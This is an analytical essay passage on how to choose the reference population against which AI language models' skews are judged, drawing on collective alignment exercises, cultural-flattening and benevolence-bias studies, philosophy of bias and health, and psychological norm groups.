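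Researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left conflicts between groups for later work. The process directly updated a document, and any change in a model would depend on how OpenAI later trained it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

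### Keeping the disagreement in the document

Beltoft and colleagues want a constitution to record disagreements of this kind. Their proposal gives each provision one of three labels:

- Settled: people have converged on a text. Provisions based on human rights start out in this category.
- Contested: an informed disagreement about values persists between groups. The document then contains the main version and the minority versions.
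- Underdetermined: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because countries have conflicting laws.

The proposal names its population more clearly than most, since a Danish model would answer to the people of Denmark. It doesn't specify what a model should do with a contested provision. The model could present all the versions, use the main one by default or refer the matter to a human. The first two options resemble Overton and steerable pluralism.

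To test whether hostile participants could take over the process, Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, split evenly between developers and randomly selected citizens. When hostile citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, the process held up until more than 55% of citizens were hostile. When they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, it held up with as many as 80% hostile.

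Much of this robustness comes from the assumption that every developer acts in good faith. With three quarters of the seats, the simulated developers could protect the constitution from any number of hostile citizens, but they could also outvote honest ones. The simulation also labels each provision as harmful or harmless in advance. In a real dispute over guardrails or religion, people disagree about which provisions are harmful, so whoever supplied the labels would already have chosen whose judgment counts.

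Beltoft and colleagues borrow Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which distinguishes consulting people from giving them power. They place public suggestions in their own process mostly at the level she called tokenism, because the committee has the final say. OpenAI's exercise belongs at that level too. Collective Constitutional AI is a little higher because votes and a formula selected the principles, but the researchers still moderated the statements and set the cutoff.

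### Closer to each culture, but more alike

A developer can name its populations and still lose the differences between them in training. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, used World Values Survey answers from 14 countries to train six small models (4 to 9 billion parameters). They told each model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a female Chinese teacher, and measured alignment and diversity. Alignment was how closely the model's answers matched those of real people who fit the description. Diversity was how much the model's answers differed between people from different countries.

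Training raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a scale of 100. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 for real people. On a typical question, people used 3.6 different answers, while the trained models used between one and two.

The models had learned from individual people's answers, not from national averages, so the loss of variety isn't simply a result of averaging the training data. The way alignment is scored may be part of the explanation. Suppose a group's answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the score counts exact matches with randomly chosen members. A model that reproduced this split would match 30% of the time ($0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2$). A model that always gave the most common answer would score higher, matching 40% of the time, even though it represented the group's range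 of answers less faithfully.

But the trained models didn't always choose the most common answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents answered "somewhat" and 27% answered "not very much", while nearly every trained model always answered "not very much". Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that this is a safe middle position, because their score gives partial credit for near misses. By their formula, though, always answering "somewhat" would have scored about 0.79, compared with about 0.74 for "not very much". So the models' answers lost variety without earning the best available score.

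The human figure of 37.9 is also a hard target to reach. Two teachers from the same country, with the same age and education, can disagree, and seven characteristics aren't enough to predict which of them holds which view. A model that always made the best guess would therefore vary less than people do. Some of the variety that disappeared in training may also have been wrong, since alignment rose as diversity fell. A drop from 17.5 to 0.5 in one model is still hard to defend, because that model gave almost the same answers for people from Nigeria, China and New Zealand. Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested only supervised fine-tuning, so training on comparisons might work better or worse.

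### Stereotypes and small groups

Telling a model which group to represent can make it exaggerate the group's differences from everyone else. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. Wu and Bodhwani reply that researchers should check whether a label moves the model toward the group's real answers, not just away from its default answers. They measure the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers before and after adding the label, then subtract the second distance from the first. A positive result means the label moved the model closer to the group's answers.

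This check can still miss a caricature. Suppose 20% of drivers favor car-free streets, the unlabeled model favors them half the time, and the model answering as a driver never does. The distance falls from 0.3 to 0.2, which gives a positive result of 0.1, even though the model's answers no longer reflect the drivers who favor the idea. Wu and Bodhwani's other suggestion, to include questions on which groups hardly differ, would help more, because a model that relies on stereotypes will tend to produce false differences there. Developers can also show a model real answers from members of a group instead of relying on the group's name.

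Surveys collect few answers from small groups. In a random survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population would supply about 20 respondents. If half of them favored something, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. Splitting the group evenly by gender would raise it to about 31 for each half. A model could then appear to misrepresent a group only because the survey happened to draw unusual members of it.

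One remedy is to interview more people from small groups and correct the weights afterward. Another is partial pooling, which combines a small group's data with data from similar groups. Pooling makes estimates more stable by pulling those for small groups toward those for larger ones, which could hide a real difference. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state their pooling assumptions and report how many people each estimate rests on. That is sensible, although researchers will still have to conclude that they don't know what members of some groups think.

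### Reproducing prejudice

If 10% of a population holds a hateful view, a model that matches the population's opinions in proportion will express that view in 10% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first filtering out unreasonable answers. If the remaining views had 60% and 30% support, the model would then give them 67% and 33% of the time. It would represent only the people whose views passed the filter, and someone would have to choose that filter, with rights charters as one candidate.

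A related weakness of Overton pluralism is that listing a fringe position beside a widely held one can make them look equally credible. A model could reduce this false balance by stating how much support each position has, but that again requires a population in which to measure support.

Wu and Bodhwani's best reply to the problem of prejudice is to separate describing people from deciding how to treat them. A model that simulates a survey should include hateful answers, because leaving them out would make the simulation wrong. That reason doesn't apply to a model that advises a user, so matching a population's opinions is a reasonable standard for simulation but a poor one for advice, even if the same underlying model does both.

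### Personalization as a way out

Developers could perhaps avoid choosing a population by adapting the model to each user. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think people's conflicting wishes make this worth considering. In their data, 12% of participants asked for some kind of customization and 1% opposed it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate subject, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a model represents the disagreements in a population. The dispute is partly about labels, but Wu and Bodhwani are right that personalization and pluralism need different evidence.

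Personalization works well for harmless differences of taste, such as humor or the length of an answer. It is riskier for values, which people sometimes change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled assistants that learn a user's values and also influence them. The assistant updates its estimate $M$ of the user's values $V$ by

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

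where $\lambda$ is its learning rate. Suppose a user's position on some scale moves from 0 to 1 and stays there. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the assistant's estimate is only 0.65 after ten updates. In the model, the assistant meanwhile pulls the user back toward that outdated estimate, and a strong enough pull can leave people stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances.

The researchers built the pull into their equations, so the simulation doesn't show that real assistants have this effect. They do cite a randomized experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views. Their preferred remedy is an assistant that adapts faster, which would reduce the problem without removing the influence.

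A personalized model also needs a default for users it knows nothing about and for those who never change their settings. It needs limits too, since few people think a chatbot should agree with everything a user believes. OpenAI invests in customizable personalities but also ran its public exercise because it considers defaults powerful. An individual user's preferences can't determine the default or the limits, because the default applies before the model knows the user and the limits sometimes apply against the user's wishes.

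## Reasons for preferring one reference population to another

A developer who sets a chatbot's defaults by measuring what some group of people do assumes that departing from that group's behavior is a fault. Sometimes it is, but the measurement can't show this by itself. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. They cite figures showing that women make up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from a statistical standard, the general population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on how the gap arose and on what a fair distribution of jobs would look like.

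Meeting one standard can mean violating another. If an algorithm that allocates healthcare learns from accurate data about an unfair system, it may keep the system unfair. Danks and London suggest that developers might instead deliberately train it on data showing the distribution they want, making it statistically biased in order to meet a moral standard.

When the standard is statistical, Danks and London choose the reference population based on the system's intended use. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may fit Pittsburgh's driving habits perfectly, but it is biased relative to American driving if the manufacturer means to sell it throughout the United States. This criterion works well for a car with a defined market but is much less decisive for a chatbot that a company offers to nearly everyone for nearly any purpose.

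### When a departure is a fault

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), argues that objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. The word "systematic" excludes random mistakes, and Jyoti Kishore's 2024 review of the book explains that "genuine" excludes mere conventions and statistical averages. Her example is a driver who violates a moral norm against discrimination by canceling bookings only when the passenger is a black woman.

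By this account, a reward model that picks the worse answer more often when the text is in African American English is plausibly biased, because it fails to treat relevantly similar users alike. The account is harder to apply to overuse of "delve", because no genuine norm sets how often a writer may use the word. A high rate therefore isn't objectionable in itself. It might still violate another norm, such as being clear to readers, but a critic would then have to show that readers are worse off.

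Language complicates Kelly's contrast between genuine norms and conventions, because usage partly determines what is correct. A new sense of a word would become correct if nearly all English speakers began using it, but wife-beating would not become acceptable even if nearly everyone approved of it. What people do is therefore better evidence about spelling and word meanings than about values.

Kelly's account may also count too many things as bias. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a hypothetical basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often for both teams. The referee departs systematically from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly accepts that similar cases, such as someone who always mispronounces a word, look like counterexamples. He replies that he is refining the concept for theoretical purposes, not capturing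 every ordinary use of it. The difference hardly matters to a developer, who should correct a systematic error whether or not it is called bias.

A rival account treats bias as neutral. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes it as whatever guides a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which is usually true and helps people see depth. Learning algorithms also need assumptions to generalize from their training examples to new cases, so a language model with no bias in this sense couldn't predict anything. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Much of this disagreement is about the word, and distinguishing skews from faults avoids it. Which norms are genuine remains an open question, and none of these accounts specifies a reference population.

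### Health and its reference classes

Philosophers of medicine have argued about a similar choice since the 1970s. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, wanted a definition of health that depended only on biological facts. His definition has four parts:

1. The reference class is an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine.
2. A body part's normal function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class.
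3. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

Boorse defined health in terms of function as well as statistics, because red hair is unusual but healthy, and atherosclerosis is unhealthy even though nearly everyone has some. His standard counts a departure from the norm as disease only when function is worse, so unusually good lungs are not a disease. Similarly, a model that spells better than its users differs from them without being defective.

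Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, objects to Boorse that the facts don't determine which reference classes to use. If heavy drinkers formed their own class, a damaged liver would be typical of that class and so count as healthy. Boorse can't exclude the class on the grounds that heavy drinkers' livers are diseased, because he would then be using the concept he is trying to define. Kingma also considers whether Boorse's classes are special because they are natural, uniform or designed. She argues that people with a genetic syndrome can be as uniform as people of one sex, and that both sex and the syndrome are genetic.

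Kingma's most important example is homosexuality, which Boorse's theory classifies as a disease because it interferes with reproductive function that is typical among all men. (Boorse denied that this made it bad or in need of treatment.) If sexual orientation were added to the list of reference classes, the theory would classify homosexuality as healthy. Kingma expects Boorse to reply that a different list would define a different concept, not health. She accepts this, but points out that his theory then can't settle whether homosexuality is a disease, because the answer depends on which reference classes were chosen beforehand.

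The choice of reference population also affects ordinary medicine. Doctors usually diagnose osteoporosis by comparing a patient's bone density with that of young adults, so an 80-year-old woman can have the disease even if her bones are typical for her age. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* uses the condition to argue that Boorse's reference classes don't match medical practice.

In defense of Boorse, *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) argues that the charge of circularity demands too much of a definition, and that defenders of his approach needn't accept that personal or cultural values separate health from disease. *Health as a Secondary Property* concedes that the choice of classes isn't objective but denies that this makes disease a matter of values. Neither reply does much to weaken Kingma's narrower point that anyone who uses a reference class to settle a dispute should give the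 other side a reason for choosing it.

That point also applies to language models. Comparing a chatbot only with people who use it every day would be something like comparing heavy drinkers with one another, since those people may have picked up its habits. But the choice of reference is even less constrained for models than for bodies. A model doesn't belong to any human population, so it isn't a member of the class that sets the standard, as a patient is. Boorse could also appeal to survival and reproduction as goals that organisms have without anyone assigning them, whereas people assign a chatbot its goals.

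### Norm groups in psychological tests

In psychological testing, a raw score means little until someone compares it with the scores of a norm group, the people whose results the test's publisher collected for this purpose. As an invented example, suppose adults in general average 25 on a vocabulary test and applicants to a selective university average 35, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. A score of 30 is then higher than 84% of adults' scores but only 16% of applicants'.

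Psychologists expect a test's publisher to describe whom it tested, when, and how it chose them, and they expect the test's user to pick a comparison group that suits the decision. An admissions office needs to compare an applicant with other applicants, while a doctor checking for the effects of a stroke needs to compare the patient with people of similar age and education. Norms also go out of date. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so old norms made later test takers look cleverer than they were.

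The same requirements would improve most claims about skewed models. Bommasani and Liang borrow other tools from this tradition, including checks on whether a measure predicts what it should. They compared measures of gender bias in word representations with trends in American employment. Their own measure correlated strongly with those trends, while some older measures were uncorrelated or correlated in the wrong direction. This is a good reason to trust their measure as a record of who does which jobs, but not to make current employment the standard.

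A norm group shows where someone stands without implying that everyone should be average. No one trains a person with a large vocabulary to score closer to the average, but a developer who finds a skew may well train the model toward the reference population. Because a norm group doesn't show how people should perform, some tests use a fixed requirement instead. For example, a driving examiner fails a candidate who runs a red light, however many other drivers do it. A fixed requirement is often also more suitable than a comparison with any population for judging a model's factual accuracy or its treatment of users.

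### Five grounds for choosing a population

When it is appropriate to compare a model with people, there are at least five reasons for choosing one group over another, and they can conflict even over a small matter. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft letters that doctors check and send to patients. The model writes "hypertension" in half of the letters that mention the condition and "high blood pressure" in the other half. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each group would choose "hypertension" for such a letter.

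| Ground | Population it favors | Would choose "hypertension" | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use the system | Doctors | 85% | Underuse |
| It affects them | Patients | 15% | Overuse |
| They have relevant skill | Specialists in writing for patients | 5% | Overuse |
| They did the training work | Annotators | 50% | Normal |
| They have equal standing | All adults in the country | 25% | Overuse |

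One reason to choose a tool's users as the reference population is that the tool should serve them, so their habits or preferences should set its defaults. But a product's design partly determines who uses it. If a chatbot's English suits Americans better than Kenyans, more Americans will keep using it, and a comparison with current users will then show little skew. A developer can avoid this by comparing with the intended users instead, as Danks and London do with the car. But who counts as an intended user depends on the company's plans, so a company could exclude a group it serves badly. In the hospital case, choosing users as the reference also favors people who already know what "hypertension" means.

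**Being affected.** People who bear the consequences of a system's behavior have a claim on how it behaves, whether or not they use it. The patients don't use the system, but they are the ones who suffer if they misunderstand a letter. Danks and London discuss a self-driving car that must divide risk between its passengers and people outside. Some people think it should minimize total casualties and others think it may protect its passengers first, so either design will look biased to someone.

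This ground is useless for choosing a population for a chatbot with a billion users as a whole, because the chatbot affects nearly everyone. It is more useful for a particular behavior. When an AI-text detector wrongly flags human writing, for example, the harm falls on honest writers whose prose resembles a machine's. Using this ground still requires deciding which harms count and how much. Danks and London add that if protecting passengers were the only way to make people trust self-driving cars, and the cars greatly reduced traffic deaths, favoring passengers might be best overall.

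Some people are better at recognizing a good answer, and their judgments should count for more. This favors engineers for code, doctors for diagnoses and professional writers for prose. But it is hard to decide which skill is relevant. Doctors know the most about blood pressure, but they may be poor judges of what a patient will understand. Experts can also agree because they trained in the same places, which may be true of the writers who judged AI prose more harshly than ordinary readers did.

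The best reply is that some expertise can pass an independent test. A program runs or crashes, and patients can answer questions about a letter they have just read. Where such a test exists, the argument for experts is strong, but mainly because experts predict the test's results. If the specialists' letters confused patients, the hospital should trust the patients' answers over the specialists' judgment. Literary prose has no comparable test, so the argument there is weaker, but it still has some merit because trained readers can at least explain what they object to.

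Annotators are the right reference population for a narrow diagnostic question, which is whether training taught the model what they actually preferred. There are also arguments for using them more broadly. The model learned from answers they wrote and ranked, so it seems odd to call it skewed for reflecting their choices, and they might deserve some say because they did the work. But a company paid them to apply its instructions, and the model answers people who had no part in choosing them. Helping to build something doesn't entitle a worker to decide its design. Someone could reply that annotators are often poorly paid and that treating their English as a defect adds an insult. That is a good argument for paying them properly and not stigmatizing their English, but it doesn't show that the model should use that English with everyone else.

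**Equal standing.** Nobody's way of speaking or opinion counts for less because of their nationality, income or education. Without a special reason to do otherwise, a developer should therefore count everyone equally. This favors using a whole national population as the reference, or all English speakers when the question is about English words. It is the most attractive default because nobody has to qualify for inclusion.

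The weakness of the argument from equal standing is that people with equal standing aren't equally reliable, and counting everyone's answers equally lets a majority outvote a minority on matters that affect the minority most. A defender can reply that equal standing belongs to people, not to each of their answers. Respecting people equally might mean protecting their rights, as human rights charters try to do, or treating opposite political requests the same way. This reply is convincing, but it replaces the population average with a rule, so equal standing is no longer a reason to prefer a particular reference population on those questions.

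None of the five grounds seems to outweigh the others in every case. In the hospital, being affected matters most, because the letter is meant to inform the patient, who can't easily switch to another system. The user's preferences matter much more for a tool that helps a novelist brainstorm, since few other people are affected. Skill matters more as mistakes become more harmful and harder for users to notice.

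### Models that answer more kindly than people

All five grounds assume that resembling the right people would be an improvement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, provide a useful test of that assumption, because the skew they found is toward kindness. They asked models to answer 406 questions from social surveys and a study of decision-making as if they were particular people, whose characteristics came from real respondents. They ordered the $N$ possible answers to each question from least to most benevolent and calculated

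$$BTB = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{i}{N}\,(F_i - G_i)$$

where $F_i$ is the share of the model's answers that chose option $i$ and $G_i$ is the share of people's. A positive score means that the model answered more kindly. On a question with four options, a score of 0.06 means that its average answer was about a quarter of a step kinder.

The average score was 0.066 for questions about avoiding harm, 0.059 for questions where one answer makes a person look good, and only 0.001 for emotional softening. Li and colleagues describe these as results for 18 models, but their table lists 23. All 23 had positive scores in the first two categories, except Grok 4.1 Fast on avoiding harm. The skew in those two categories is therefore small but very consistent.

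Post-training probably causes much of the skew toward kindness. When Li and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at five sizes, the post-trained version was kinder at four of them, though this is direct evidence for only one family of models. The researchers also told three models to play antisocial people who tolerated harm. Even then, the models' answers about helping others, avoiding harm and looking good didn't fall below the average for real people. A survey sample will include some unkind people, so a model that can't portray them convincingly is a poor substitute for one.

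Li and colleagues could remove the average skew without retraining. They divided each answer's probability by its probability under a neutral persona, raised to a power $\alpha$, then rescaled the results to sum to one. In one Qwen model, an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 brought the skew close to zero in all six categories, while an $\alpha$ of 1 pushed several below the human average.

They describe this as restoring the human distribution, but the score can't show that. Suppose four answers are numbered from 1 (least kind) to 4 (kindest). Half of the people choose 1 and half choose 4, while the model splits its answers evenly between 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the score is 0, but the total variation distance is 1 because the model never gives an answer that any person gave.

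The human baseline has problems too. Two of the four sources are American surveys, and the World Values Survey covers regions unevenly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. People also tend to give interviewers answers that make them look good, so the baseline partly reflects how they want to appear. A model that gives even more virtuous answers may be further still from how people behave.

Wu and Bodhwani's distinction between simulating people and advising them applies here too. The kindness is a fault in a simulated survey, but greater reluctance to cause harm is probably an improvement in an assistant. Li and colleagues also see a conflict between training models to behave well and using them to represent people, though they hope better training could achieve both.

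Kindness isn't always good in an assistant. Someone who asks whether a landlord's unexplained charge is legitimate needs an accurate answer more than a charitable one. The models' shift toward charitable interpretations was small on average, but a larger shift could cost users money. Whether the human average would be better depends on how often people judge landlords correctly.

### Whether a relative claim says anything

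If every skew is relative to a reference, a critic can seemingly make any model look biased, and a company can make the same model look fine, by choosing a suitable population. Calling a model "biased" would then express only the speaker's preferences. Danks and London call a bare accusation of bias "uninformative" because it leaves out the standard, the size of the deviation and whether the deviation is objectionable.

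A claim that a model is skewed can be informative, and can be true or false, when it names its reference population. A train's speed is also relative to something, usually the ground, but whether the train is moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the ground doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Similarly, anyone with the letters and the survey can check whether the hospital's model uses "hypertension" more often than its patients would. Some skews also remain when the reference population changes. GPT-3.5's rate for "delve" was far above the rate in every human corpus that Juzek and Ward checked.

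The choice of reference is harder to settle, but it isn't arbitrary. A hospital that chose doctors as its reference would struggle to explain why letters for patients should suit people who already understand such letters. Kelly goes further and holds that some norms are genuine whether or not the people involved accept them. On his view, both sides of a dispute often call each other biased because each measures the other against the norms it considers correct. Someone who doubts that there are genuine norms can still reject a reference that defeats the system's purpose.

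*Measuring the Machine* recommends the more cautious approach of describing the values a model expresses without saying what the model ought to be. This is sensible for a benchmark that many people will use for different purposes. A developer has to decide what the model ought to be, because any released model has some set of defaults, and leaving them unchanged is also a decision.

It is still reasonable to worry that a reference population was chosen for convenience. A company that measures its model against ten populations and publishes only the most flattering result misleads people about the model, even if that result is accurate. Naming the reference population and the reason for choosing it before measuring would make this harder. So would publishing the result for the population with the strongest competing claim to be the reference. In the hospital example, that would mean reporting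 the figure for patients even if the hospital preferred the one for doctors.
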